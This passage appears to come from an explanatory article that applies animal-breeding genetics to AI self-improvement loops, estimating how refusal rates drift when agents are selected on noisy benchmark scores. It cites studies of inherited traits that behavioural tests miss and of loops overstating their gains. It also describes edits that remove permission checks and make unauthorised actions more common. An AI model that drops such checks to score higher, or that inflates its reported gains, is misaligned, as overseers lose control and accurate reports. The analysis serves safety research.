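The conversion works reasonably well on real animals. In *Comparison of linear and threshold models for genetic evaluation of morphological defects*, the heritability of depigmentation in Nellore cattle was 0.54 on the underlying scale. The formula converted this to 0.12, and a direct estimate from the yes-or-no records gave 0.11.

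For copied agents, however, 0.036 is too low. Step 2 assumes that the risk of failure rises in a straight line with liability, but the risk climbs steeply for the few agents with a very high liability. This curve produces non-additive genetic variance, which copies also inherit. Wray, Yang and colleagues (2010), in *The Genetic Interpretation of Area under the ROC Curve in Genomic Profiling*, explain that for rare diseases, most of the genetic variance on the observed scale is of this kind. Their formula for identical twins gives a broad-sense heritability of about 0.12 in the same example, so an unedited copy of an agent that failed would itself fail about 13% of the time, compared with 1% for a random agent.

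Even so, selecting against a rare harm with one test per agent achieves very little. If a loop has ten candidates per generation and a 1% failure rate, no candidate fails in about 90% of generations, so there is nothing to select against. In a large population, discarding every agent that failed would lower the next generation's failure rate from 1% to only 0.96% on the additive figure, or 0.88% for exact copies, because most agents with a high liability would have passed by luck.

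A cow either has a defect or doesn't, but a researcher can give an agent 100 tasks and measure how often it fails. If the part of liability that isn't inherited varies independently from task to task, the heritability of the measured failure rate rises from 0.12 with one task to about 0.93 with 100.

The underlying tendency can also change a lot before anyone notices. If it rose by half a standard deviation, the failure rate would go from 1% to 3.4%. De Villemereuil and colleagues recommend predicting such changes on the underlying scale and then converting them, because the breeder's equation can be substantially wrong when applied directly to traits that don't follow a normal distribution.

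The threshold model assumes that many small influences add up to the liability. It would be a poor guide if a single edit made a rare failure common by removing a confirmation step. Descendants would then inherit the failure almost as reliably as the edit itself.

### What researchers have measured in AI systems

Literature searches turn up no direct estimate of how heritable a safety trait is in self-improving agents. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that reproduction discards subtle safety boundaries through "lossy inheritance". A parent–offspring regression could test that claim. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that models consistently became less safe after training on self-generated data, but a fall in the average doesn't show whether safer parents have safer offspring.

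The evidence is better for traits other than safety. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) used the family tree of 2,934 public language models to predict their benchmark results. Knowing which models descended from which raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance by up to 7 to 10 percentage points. *Machine Zygote* (2026) describes artificial agents with two parents each. The parents' identities accounted for roughly 36% to 53% of the variance in five traits, including speed and exploration. The paper warns that this isn't a heritability, partly because one parent's effect depended substantially on the other parent.

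*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment with the longest line of descent. The researchers trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to prefer owls. Each copy then continued thousands of number sequences, and a filter kept only the answers made up of digits and punctuation. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, had it produce numbers for the next copy, and repeated this for ten generations. Only the first model in each line was trained on text about owls.

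When asked to choose an animal, the first models always mentioned owls. The next generation did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the original model never did in 300 attempts. After the first drop, each generation kept about 90% of its parent's rate on average. The researchers also measured how far each model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) had moved from the original model's in the direction typical of the owl-trained models. By the tenth generation, this shift was still 57.5% of its starting size.

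The researchers then removed the default system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. Without it, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but the internal shift remained positive on every prompt. To test whether this shift could make a model mention owls, the researchers added the difference between a tenth-generation model and the original to the original model's activations. At the strongest setting they report, the original model mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers, still without the system prompt. The same procedure had no effect when the difference came from a line that had never learned to prefer owls.

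A model can therefore inherit a trait that a behavioural test doesn't detect. If the test used only a system prompt that doesn't elicit the trait, every parent and child might score zero, and the trait would seem not to be heritable. Testing each generation under several system prompts, including the one used in training, would reduce that risk. The internal probe is harder to apply, because building it required models known to have the trait.

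The experiment doesn't measure the heritability of safety. It tested a harmless preference and involved no selection. The researchers also chose two of the three lines because an unusually large share of their answers passed the filter. Each generation started again from the original model, whereas a loop that keeps training the same weights might preserve a trait better or strengthen it. Vo and colleagues leave open whether a model that no longer shows the preference at all can still pass it on.

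## Calculating how strongly a loop selects on its score

Heritability is one factor in the breeder's equation. The other, the selection differential, depends on how the loop chooses survivors or parents. To compare selection rules, breeders divide the selection differential on the score by the standard deviation of the candidates' scores, σ. The result is the selection intensity, i. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and the kept candidates average 5 points above the mean, i is 1. Since S = i × σ, the breeder's equation becomes:

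R = h² × i × σ

*forqs* (2013) describes a program that simulates breeding. Its simulated responses to selection agreed with the breeder's equation at heritabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, when anywhere from the top 20% to the top 80% of individuals reproduced.

### Keeping the best candidates

Many loops make K candidates from one incumbent and keep the one with the highest score. If scores are normally distributed, i is the expected value of the largest of K random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

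| Candidates, K | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity, i | 0 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.77 |

Going from 4 candidates per generation to 16 quadruples the testing but raises the selection intensity by only about 70%. With one candidate per generation, the loop can select only by comparing that candidate with the incumbent.

Other loops keep the top fraction p of candidates. In a large population, the intensity is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off, divided by p. This gives 0.80 for the top half and 1.27 for the top quarter. Cantú-Paz, in *Selection Intensity in Genetic Algorithms with Generation Gaps*, notes that the formula is accurate for populations above about 50. It overestimates the intensity in smaller ones. For example, keeping the best two of four candidates gives an intensity of 0.66 rather than 0.80.

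In a tournament, the loop draws a few versions at random from its population and makes the highest-scoring one a parent. The selection intensity is the same as for keeping the best of that many versions, so it is 0.56 for tournaments between two versions.

A loop can also select twice, once when it chooses parents and again when it discards old versions. Cantú-Paz shows that both steps contribute to the total strength of selection. Discarding the worst scorers creates selection even if the loop picks parents at random.

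### Score-weighted parents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the selection differential is the average score weighted by each agent's chance of becoming a parent, minus the unweighted average score.

Suppose an archive holds four agents that score 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. Ignoring the penalty for existing children, the DGM's formula gives them weights of 0.047, 0.119, 0.269 and 0.5. The next parent's expected score is 43.1%, and the archive's average is 35%, so the selection differential is 8.1 points. Dividing that by the archive's standard deviation, 11.2 points, gives a selection intensity of 0.72. If the 50% agent is the parent of the other three, the penalty cuts its weight to 0.125, and the intensity falls to 0.31.

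The intensity also changes as the archive improves, because the DGM's weighting curve flattens above 50%. A childless 40% agent is 2.3 times as likely to become a parent as a childless 30% agent, but a 90% agent is only 1.03 times as likely as an 80% agent. The DGM would therefore almost stop selecting on the score if most of its archive scored that well. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a later system that avoids this by moving the midpoint of the curve as scores rise.

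Evolutionary game theorists use "selection intensity" for a different quantity. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who copy one another's choice of AI assistant. Each user compares payoffs with a random peer and is more likely to copy the peer if the peer's payoff is higher. The selection intensity, β, controls how steeply this probability rises with the gap in payoffs. Researchers choose β in advance, as they do the 10 in the DGM's formula. The breeders' intensity also depends on how much the scores vary, so β can't be used in the breeder's equation.

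### How noise in the score wastes selection

Copied agents pass on their true performance but not the error in their measured scores, so the heritability of the score is:

h² = s² / (s² + v/n)

Here s is the standard deviation of true performance among the candidates, n is the number of test items and v is the noise variance per item. Only errors that differ between candidates count towards v. If they all answer the same unusually easy items, their scores rise together and their ranking stays the same. To estimate v, a researcher can subtract one candidate's result from another's on each item and halve the variance of these differences.

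The selection differential on true performance follows in four steps.

1. Plot each candidate's true performance against its measured score. The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the measured score.
2. The errors are unrelated to true performance, so the covariance is s².
3. The variance of the measured score is s² + v/n, so the slope is h².
4. A candidate that scores d points above average is therefore, on average, only h² × d points better than average. Averaging over the kept candidates gives:

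true differential = h² × measured differential

Step 4 requires the relationship to be a straight line, which it is if true performance and error are both normally distributed.

From here on, suppose the invented coding agent's loop keeps a single incumbent. Each generation, it proposes four candidates and replaces the incumbent with the highest-scoring candidate, even if the incumbent scored higher. The candidates' true performance has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the noise variance is 0.1 per item.

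With 16 items, the variance of true performance is 0.03², or 0.0009, and the noise variance is 0.1/16, or 0.00625. The heritability is 0.0009/0.00715, or about 0.13. The measured scores have a standard deviation of 8.46 points, so the winner should score 1.03 × 8.46, or 8.7 points, above the average candidate, but its true performance is only 1.1 points better.

| Test items | Heritability of the score | Winner's measured advantage | Winner's real advantage |
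|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.13 | 8.7 | 1.1 |
| 64 | 0.37 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| 256 | 0.70 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

With 16 items, the loop achieves about a third of the selection that a perfect test would allow. In general, this share is the square root of the heritability. Miller and Goldberg modelled the same loss for tournament selection in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*. On a simple bit-counting problem with a wide range of noise levels, their model accurately predicted how fast a genetic algorithm would converge.

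### The winner's curse

The rest of the winner's measured advantage is luck. A candidate can win by being good, by being lucky or by some of both, so the winner's score tends to be too high even though the average candidate's is not. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the expected size of this winner's curse:

winner's curse = (1 − h²) × i × σ

For the invented loop, it is 7.6 points with 16 items, 3.2 with 64 and 1.1 with 256.

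More candidates make selection stronger but also create more chances for one to score well by luck. If the hypothetical loop can run 256 evaluations per generation, it could divide them in several ways.

| Candidates × items | Winner's real advantage | Winner's curse |
|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 1.9 | 13.1 |
| 8 × 32 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 4 × 64 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 2 × 128 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The first three options select about equally well, but the winner's score is four times as inflated with 16 candidates as it is with 4. Hu and Tang tried similar splits in real loops and found differences too small to distinguish from chance.

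The formula describes the best scorer before the loop decides whether to accept it. Loops that accept a candidate only if it beats the incumbent exaggerate their gains further when most edits are harmful. Suppose a loop has one candidate, whose true score is 8 points below the incumbent's, and the error in the measured difference has a standard deviation of 8 points. The candidate will appear better 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53 standard deviations, or about 12 points, so the loop records an average gain of about 4 points despite a true loss of 8.

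### Qwen models rewriting their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested the theory on loops in which language models rewrite their own instructions. In the main experiments, a small Qwen2.5 model did a task, saw four of its mistakes and wrote four new versions of its instruction. The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). The loop replaced the current instruction with the best new version if that version scored higher, a rule called greedy acceptance. It used the same set of 16, 64 or 256 items in every generation. The researchers measured true performance on 600 items that the loop never used.

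In some runs, every candidate was scored on held-out items. On TREC, most first rewrites of the one-sentence starting instruction improved it. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task. The average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points, so the mutation bias on the score was negative. Using stronger models to write the instructions made little difference.

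These runs also tested the formula for the true differential. With 16 items, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured advantage over its generation was real. Across nine combinations of model, task and software, the predicted share differed from the observed share by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The predicted share was too high when a few rewrites were disastrous, because the formula assumes a normal distribution, in which such extremes are very rare.

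The researchers then ran a larger study with a plan fixed in advance. They ran eight greedy loops of 20 generations each for every combination of model, task and test size. The table compares the smallest and largest tests, with all figures in percentage points.

| Model and task | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 items | Same, 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
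|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| Larger model, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Smaller model, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Smaller model, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 test items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. Larger tests also produced better instructions on TREC, but had no clear benefit on the other tasks. On Banking77 with 16 items, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

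Much of the real gain on TREC came from improving a very poor starting instruction. Hu and Tang also ran loops with 16 items on a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction. The average reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 points on TREC and +0.2 on Banking77.

### What reusing one test set changes

The formulas assume a fresh test set in each generation. If an incumbent scored above its true level by luck, its score would tend to fall back to that level on fresh items, but it keeps the inflated score on reused ones. With 16 items, the incumbent's score was inflated by an average of 7.6 points more than the starting instruction's in the first three generations and 13.6 points more in the last ten. With 256 items, the average difference was only 1.7 points in the last ten.

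An incumbent that scored well by luck is also harder to beat, a possible effect that Hu and Tang call lock-in. Their model was accurate on average for changes accepted in the first generation, before the loop had reused any items. With 16 items, scores overstated the gains from those changes by 9.1 points, and the model predicted 9.0. Later changes had to beat an incumbent that had already won on the same items. Scores overstated their gains by only 5.2 points, while the model predicted 9.7. Lock-in would explain the difference, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

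Over 20 generations, the loops accepted an average of only about two changes with 16 items and five with 256. The agent did not change in the other generations. The invented loop replaces its incumbent every generation, so it accumulates changes much faster than a greedy loop of the same length.

Drawing new items each generation may not help. In one small comparison on TREC, with 64 items and three runs of each kind, drawing new items raised the number of accepted changes from 16 to 33 but lowered the held-out gain from 21.3 to 14.4 points. When most edits are harmful, every new test is another chance for a harmful edit to be accepted by luck. Reusing items inflates the loop's score but may also protect the current version from bad replacements.

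### Prompt optimisers and agent scaffolds

The same bias appears in two widely available prompt optimisers. GEPA evolves an instruction by having a model reflect on failures, while MIPROv2 searches a fixed pool of proposed instructions. Both reuse the same validation set throughout and choose the version that scores best on it. On TREC with 16 validation items, GEPA's score implied a gain of 45.0 points after a long run, but Hu and Tang measured a held-out gain of 18.5 points. With 256 items, the implied gain was 17.0 points and the held-out gain was 19.0. On Banking77 with 16 items, MIPROv2's score implied a gain of 5.0 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

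GEPA's held-out gain hardly depended on the size of the validation set. With the same number of evaluations, GEPA could build a pool of 91 versions using 16 validation items but only 9 using 256, so having more versions to choose from made up for the noisier scores from the smaller set. The winner's curse formula captured how the validation scores' overstatement of the gain changed with set size, but where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction. GEPA's published gains come from separate test sets, so this bias doesn't affect them.

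These experiments all concern instructions for short tasks. An agent that works through many steps may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, and this added noise would make the winner's curse larger for the same spread in true performance. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied loops that rewrite an agent's scaffold, using Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. With test results as feedback, the loop raised the average first-attempt success rate only from 67.6% to 69.7%. Making five attempts with the original scaffold and keeping any that passed the tests gave 82.0%. The researchers warn that searching and reporting on the same tasks overstates the improvement. Scaffold evolution did better on long games, which provide more detailed feedback.

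### Stricter acceptance rules

An obvious remedy is to demand more evidence before replacing the incumbent. If edits change performance by an average of μ and the candidates' errors are independent, the best threshold for a single decision on fresh items is:

threshold = −μ × (noise variance / variance of true performance)

If edits to the invented agent lowered performance by 5 points on average, a candidate would have to beat the incumbent by about 35 points on a 16-item test, but by only 2.2 points on a 256-item test. With a small test, a rule strict enough to exclude most candidates that score well by luck therefore excludes almost all candidates.

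Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules. One applied a standard significance test, McNemar's test. Another chose a winner on half of the items and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half. A third, Bayesian rule set its threshold using the average effect and spread of edits in a pilot run. (The researchers also tried PACE, a published test for such loops, on single decisions.)

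In single decisions on 16 fresh items, greedy acceptance lowered held-out accuracy by an average of 0.47 points. The Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted fewer changes. But none of the three rules reliably beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule finished 2.1 points behind on average and the two-halves rule 1.6 points behind, but both differences could be due to chance. The significance test did worse on TREC, finishing 7.4 points behind with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger. It accepted only two changes in eight runs with the smaller model, so it missed most of the available improvement.

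Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove that a learner can safely modify itself if it requires a minimum improvement on validation data and limits its own complexity. Their guarantees assume independent validation data, so they don't automatically apply to a loop that repeatedly uses the same test.

### Correcting a reported gain

A researcher with item-by-item results can estimate h² for the score and shrink each winner's advantage accordingly. For greedy and stricter loops with 16 items, this correction cut the average overstatement of the total gain from 10.8 points to 0.7. The correction was much less accurate for individual tasks. With greedy acceptance, the corrected gain ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high, because shrinking can't remove the luck that builds up on a reused test.

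Testing the starting version and the final incumbent on new items works better. Hu and Tang found that testing both on 64 new items, which takes 128 extra evaluations, removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That adds about a tenth to the number of candidate evaluations in a 20-generation loop with 16 items. Detecting a gain of only a few points would still take several hundred new items.

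## Predicting how far safety moves with the score

A loop that selects only on performance can shift safety only to the extent that the two vary together among the candidates. Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966) wrote in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection* that selecting for one character "almost always leads to changes in others". In the simulated market, for example, selection for short answers lowered accuracy.

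### The Price covariance

Suppose four candidates refuse 94%, 91%, 88% and 87% of harmful requests, an average of 90%. The loop keeps the third because it has the highest score. The selection differential on safety is 88 − 90, or −2 percentage points, even though the loop never measured refusals.

A formula named after George Price and Alan Robertson gives this differential for any way of choosing survivors or parents.

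1. Let z be a candidate's refusal rate. Let w be its relative fitness, the number of offspring it leaves divided by the average number per candidate. The average of w is therefore 1.
2. Multiply each candidate's z by its w and average the results. This gives the mean refusal rate of the parents, counting each parent once per offspring.
3. Subtract the mean refusal rate of all candidates, so that S = mean(wz) − mean(z).
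4. Because mean(w) is 1, S also equals mean(wz) − mean(w) × mean(z), which is the definition of a covariance:

S = Cov(w, z)

In the example, w is 4 for the winner and 0 for the others, so S is (4 × 88)/4 − 90, which is again −2. The formula also works when high scorers are more likely, but not certain, to become parents, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. If the agents in the earlier archive, which score 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, refuse 94%, 92%, 90% and 84% of harmful requests, the expected differential on refusals is −2.75 points, ignoring the penalty for existing children.

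*Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* gives the full Price equation, which adds a term for differences between parents and their offspring:

change in mean = Cov(w, z) + mean(w × Δz)

Here Δz is the offspring's refusal rate minus the parent's. In a self-improvement loop, this second term includes the mutation bias.

A covariance in one generation doesn't prove that the score caused it. With four candidates, drift will usually produce some covariance even if the loop picks survivors at random. The covariance may also come from something that offspring don't inherit. Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘algebra of evolution’*, applied the formula to superb fairy-wrens, small Australian birds, using records of 3,808 nestlings from 26 breeding seasons. About 40% of the young birds died in the four weeks after leaving the nest, and heavier ones were more likely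 to survive. But the study found no evidence that the genes for mass and survival varied together. Birds that hatched at good times tended to be heavier and to survive, but their offspring could not inherit that timing.

Something similar could happen to AI agents. If a slow server causes timeouts, and researchers count each timeout as both a failed task and a refusal, candidates on that server will seem safer but less capable. The loop would tend to keep candidates that ran on faster servers. Those candidates would have lower measured refusal rates, but their descendants would be no less safe.

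### The correlated response

Breeders predict the inherited part of the shift with a formula for the correlated response. The formula uses the inherited spread of each trait, which is the standard deviation of the differences that candidates pass on.

1. Selection improves true performance by i × h² × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The square root of the heritability, h, is the inherited spread in performance divided by σ. The improvement is therefore i × h × the inherited spread in performance.
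2. Let r be the correlation between true performance and true safety among the candidates. Each extra point of performance goes with an average difference in safety of r × (inherited spread in safety / inherited spread in performance).
3. Multiply the two. The inherited spread in performance cancels, which leaves:

correlated response = i × h × r × inherited spread in safety

Suppose the invented loop's candidates have an inherited spread of 4 points in their refusal rates, wider than in the earlier examples, and the inherited correlation r between score and refusal rate is −0.3. The loop still keeps the best of four candidates, so the selection intensity i is 1.03. With 16 test items, the score's heritability is about 0.13, and its square root h is 0.355. The predicted change in the refusal rate is 1.03 × 0.355 × (−0.3) × 4, or about −0.44 points per generation. With 256 items, h is 0.835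 and the predicted change is −1.03 points per generation.

These figures include only the effect of selection. If edits also lowered the refusal rate by an average of 0.5 points, the expected change with 16 items would be −0.94 points per generation.

The ordinary breeder's equation, which multiplies a trait's selection differential by its heritability, does not reliably predict how far safety moves when selection acts on the score. Walsh (2018) gives an example in *Selection on Multiple Traits* in which selection on one trait raises a second trait by 5 units among the chosen parents, and the second trait's heritability is 0.3. The equation would predict a response of 1.5 units in the second trait, but the actual response could be positive, negative or zero, depending on the genetic correlation between the two traits.

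In the invented loop, the shortcut would underestimate the response, because errors in the safety probe average out among the winners. As long as those errors are unrelated to errors in the score, descendants inherit the whole expected differential.

### Why a better performance test can cost more safety

A larger performance test raises h, and the correlated response rises in proportion.

| Test items | Gain in true performance per generation | Change in refusal rate per generation |
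|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.1 | −0.44 |
| 64 | 1.9 | −0.75 |
| 256 | 2.6 | −1.03 |
| Unlimited | 3.1 | −1.24 |

A more accurate performance test therefore also selects harder on any safety trait that varies with performance. Plant breeders use the same effect. *Cost and accuracy of advanced breeding trial designs in apple* calculates how selecting apples on instrument readings would change what people taste, such as crispness and sweetness. With the genetic correlation and selection intensity held constant, the change in taste depended on how the trial design affected the apples' predicted values.

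Adding candidates has a similar effect. With 16 candidates and 16 items, the invented loop would lose 0.75 points per generation, the same as with 4 candidates and 64 items.

In every row of the table, though, the loop loses 0.4 points of refusals for each point of performance that selection adds, so a developer who stops at a fixed performance target wouldn't preserve any safety by using a noisy test. The loop would need more generations to reach the target, and mutation bias would have longer to act.

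### Negative, zero and positive correlations

Safety is likely to be negatively correlated with the score if the benchmark penalises caution. An agent that stops to ask for permission will fail a task if nobody is there to answer, and extra checks use up time on timed tasks. Edits that remove these steps would raise the score and make unauthorised actions more common.

Earlier development could also make the correlation negative. Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, explains that when breeders select for two traits together, gene variants that improve both become universal and those that harm both disappear. The remaining variants improve one trait at the expense of the other. If developers have already tuned an agent for capability and safety, they may have made most of the easy changes that help both.

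A correlation near zero is plausible if the edits that raise the score have little to do with safety. Selection for one trait doesn't always affect another. *Effects of selection for fast growth on survival rate during grow-out phase* reports a genetic correlation of −0.10 (standard error 0.09) between weight and survival in a breeding programme for giant freshwater prawns, and survival hardly changed as breeders selected for growth.

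Safety should improve with performance when unsafe behaviour comes from incompetence. An agent that deletes the wrong directory because it misread a path will probably do so less often if an edit makes it read paths correctly. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* gives an example of selection for one trait increasing another in self-copying computer programs. The ancestor performed the logical operation OR once. When the researchers rewarded only a different operation, the evolved programs performed OR an average of 21 times.

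The sign can also depend on the benchmark. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave a coding agent short statements of values based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, improved programs for six tasks, with ten runs of 15 iterations for each set of values. On a programming contest problem, every run with "openness" values, which favour bold changes, scored higher than every run with "conservation" values, which favour security and conformity. On the game 2048, the two groups of runs did about equally well.

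Statements about concern for others had even less consistent effects. Runs with these statements won about 78% of pairings against runs with no values on a circle-packing task, but only about 6% on 2048. Liang and colleagues measured performance, not safety, and kept the values fixed within each run, so the experiment gives no estimate of r. It does suggest that a correlation measured on one benchmark may not apply to another.

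### Estimating the correlation from candidates

A researcher can estimate r from a loop's own candidates, including the ones it discards.

1. Measure every candidate's performance and run a separate safety probe on it.
2. Subtract the generation's average from each result. Otherwise, if scores rise and refusals fall for unrelated reasons during the run, the two will seem correlated even if better candidates are no less safe than their siblings.
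3. Calculate the correlation between the remaining differences, pooling all the generations.
4. Divide it by the square root of the product of the two heritabilities. *Target Population of Environments for Wheat Breeding in India* makes this correction with broad-sense heritabilities, the kind that applies to copied agents.

The last step assumes that errors in the two measurements are independent. Walsh notes that shared non-inherited influences can dominate the measured correlation when heritabilities are low. Running the two tests on different, randomly assigned servers removes one such influence. Another option is to compare parents' scores with their offspring's refusal rates. In one of Walsh's worked problems on dairy cows, milk yield and fat percentage have a measured correlation of −0.20, but comparing mothers with daughters gives a genetic correlation of −0.36.

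The larger difficulty is the small sample. Twenty generations of four candidates provide 80 pairs of results, but subtracting each generation's average leaves 60 independent differences, so the measured correlation has a standard error of about 0.13. If the invented loop uses 16 test items and a 100-prompt safety probe, a true correlation of −0.3 would be measured as −0.085 on average because of noise. Correcting for that noise would give an estimate with a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 0.9, too wide to establish even the sign. With 256 test items, the interval would be roughly plus or minus 0.4.

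Detecting the correlation with 80% probability would take about 1,100 independent differences with 16 items, or about 200 with 256 items. Walsh warns that precise estimates of genetic correlations typically require extremely large experiments. For a short loop, calculating the response for several plausible values of r is often more realistic than relying on one estimate.

### Value dynamics

A five-week research project from 2026 tested predictions of this kind under the name "value dynamics". The researcher first trained Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, models with about 4 and 7 billion parameters, to have a particular value. Some came to favour risky gambles and others to write insecure code. Each then went through a loop:

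1. The model writes six answers to each prompt.
2. A judge compares each answer with an alternative and keeps the two it prefers.
3. The model trains on the answers that the judge kept.
4. The researcher measures the value again on separate prompts.

For gambling, the value was the share of answers in which the model chose the risky option. For insecure code, the original model rated the trained model's answers to three questions about its own coding habits on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment varied the judge, the source of the answers and the alternatives.

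This loop selects among answers and trains one successor, while the invented loop selects among whole agents, but the calculation is similar. The researcher called the standard deviation of the value among the answers "spread" and the correlation between the value and the judge's preferences "agreement". Their product predicts how far the average of the kept answers will differ from the average of all six. The prediction leaves out a third factor, selection intensity, but this makes little difference because the factor is about 0.95 when the best two of six normally distributed answers are kept.

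Across 367 rounds, the product of spread and agreement accounted for 80% of the variation in the observed selection differentials (R² = 0.80). The calculation used the judge's preferences from the same round, so this is only a weak test of prediction. The model also had to learn from the answers the judge selected. Predicting that the next model's value would equal the average of the kept answers gave a mean error of 0.081 over 340 rounds, compared with 0.128 for predicting no change.

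In the harder test, the researcher forecast whole runs using only the spread, agreement and mix of answers in the first round. The mean error in the final value was 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. The error grew only slightly, from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead. Most of the change happened early, and then the value levelled off.

The experiment was designed to move values, so it is easy to predict better than by assuming no change. An error of 0.118, or about 12 percentage points, would also be too large for many safety questions. A fall of 0.44 points per generation adds up to only about 9 points over 20 generations.

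Adding random error to the forecasts made the simulated runs look much like the real ones. They changed direction 1.22 times per run on average, compared with 1.20 in the real runs, and 89% of the real final values fell within ranges meant to contain 80%. But when runs differed only in their random seed, the model could not predict which would go up and which would go down. The judge's agreement depended on the answers it was judging, so it drifted as training changed those answers. In these runs, small early differences grew until the values moved in opposite directions. The drift in agreement caused most of the remaining forecast error.

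The researcher also tried changing the two quantities. In one run, the answers had become so alike that the value had stopped changing, and adding answers from the original model got it moving again. In another, risk-seeking had been rising, but it fell when the researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always preferred the less risky answer. Each result comes from a single experiment. The project covered only two small models, short loops, one training method and two values. One of those values concerned what a model said about its coding rather than the code it wrote.

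In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found a similar pattern in ordinary training. They tracked how the values of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct changed as its developers turned it into an assistant. Safety-related values rose when the model trained on example answers and fell when it trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Using only the data from those pairs, they could predict which values would change more than others, with a rank correlation of 0.741.

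### Why predictions fail over longer runs

Multiplying the invented loop's response per generation by 20 gives a fall of 8.8 points with 16 test items and 20.6 points with 256. Walsh notes that the breeder's equation strictly holds for only one generation, though in practice it usually works for several. *Using genomic prediction to detect microevolutionary change of a quantitative trait* describes the equation's predictions as reasonably accurate in breeding and laboratory experiments, but not in wild populations, where unmeasured traits and changing conditions interfere.

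A self-improvement loop is closer to breeding, because the developer knows the selection rule. But many loops also reject candidates that are slow, expensive or broken, and these filters can shift safety too. When breeders select on several traits, they need a version of the equation that handles the traits together, because separate predictions can be misleading. In Walsh's soybean example, the chosen parents had 10 units more protein than average, and the single-trait equation predicted a response of 2.7. Allowing for oil content and yield raised the prediction to 12.3, even though direct selection was for lower protein.

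Variation can also run out. Breeding from the best animals makes the next generation more alike, and most of this effect occurs in the first few generations. A single-incumbent loop gets new variation from each round of edits, but useful edits may become scarce. When Hu and Tang had Qwen3.5-4B improve a one-sentence instruction, the first generation produced 90% to 112% of the final gain. If the spread in true performance in the invented loop fell from 3 points to 1, the 16-item test would mostly measure noise. The correlated response would shrink from −0.44 to −0.16 points per generation, even if the spread in safety stayed the same.

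The predicted fall of 8.8 points also assumes that the incumbent is replaced in every generation. Hu and Tang's greedy loops with 16 items replaced the incumbent only about twice in 20 generations. At that rate, selection would probably lower refusals by one or two points.

The correlation may change during a run. Early edits might fix careless mistakes, improving both performance and safety, while later ones might save time by removing checks. In *Genetic Correlation and Response to Selection in Simulated Populations*, Parker (1966) selected for higher values of one trait in some simulated populations and lower values in others. For the first few generations, a second, unselected trait changed by similar amounts in the two directions, but later the responses became clearly unequal. A correlation measured at the start is therefore most useful for the first few replacements.

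Finally, a refusal rate can't go below 0% or above 100%. One way to allow for this is to assume that selection has a constant effect on the log-odds, the logarithm of the refusal rate divided by the compliance rate. Starting from 90%, the two methods give these refusal rates after 20 generations:

| Inherited correlation | Test items | Constant change in points | Constant change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
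| −0.3 | 16 | 81% | 77% |
| −0.3 | 256 | 69% | 48% |
| +0.3 | 16 | 99% | 96% |
| +0.3 | 256 | 111% | 99% |

The constant-points method gives an impossible result in the last row. It also understates the falls, because the same change in log-odds moves a refusal rate further when the rate is closer to 50%. An agent that began with a 99% refusal rate would fall only to about 97% with 16 items, though its log-odds would change by the same amount as in the first row.

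## Working out how far safety moves by chance

The predicted falls of 8.8 and 20.6 points are averages over many hypothetical runs of the invented loop. Drift could move a single run far from its average, and can hide the effect of selection or look just like it. The likely size of drift depends on the inherited spread in safety and on how many versions leave descendants.

### Drift among copied agents

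Suppose that a loop picks its parents at random, so that there is no selection.

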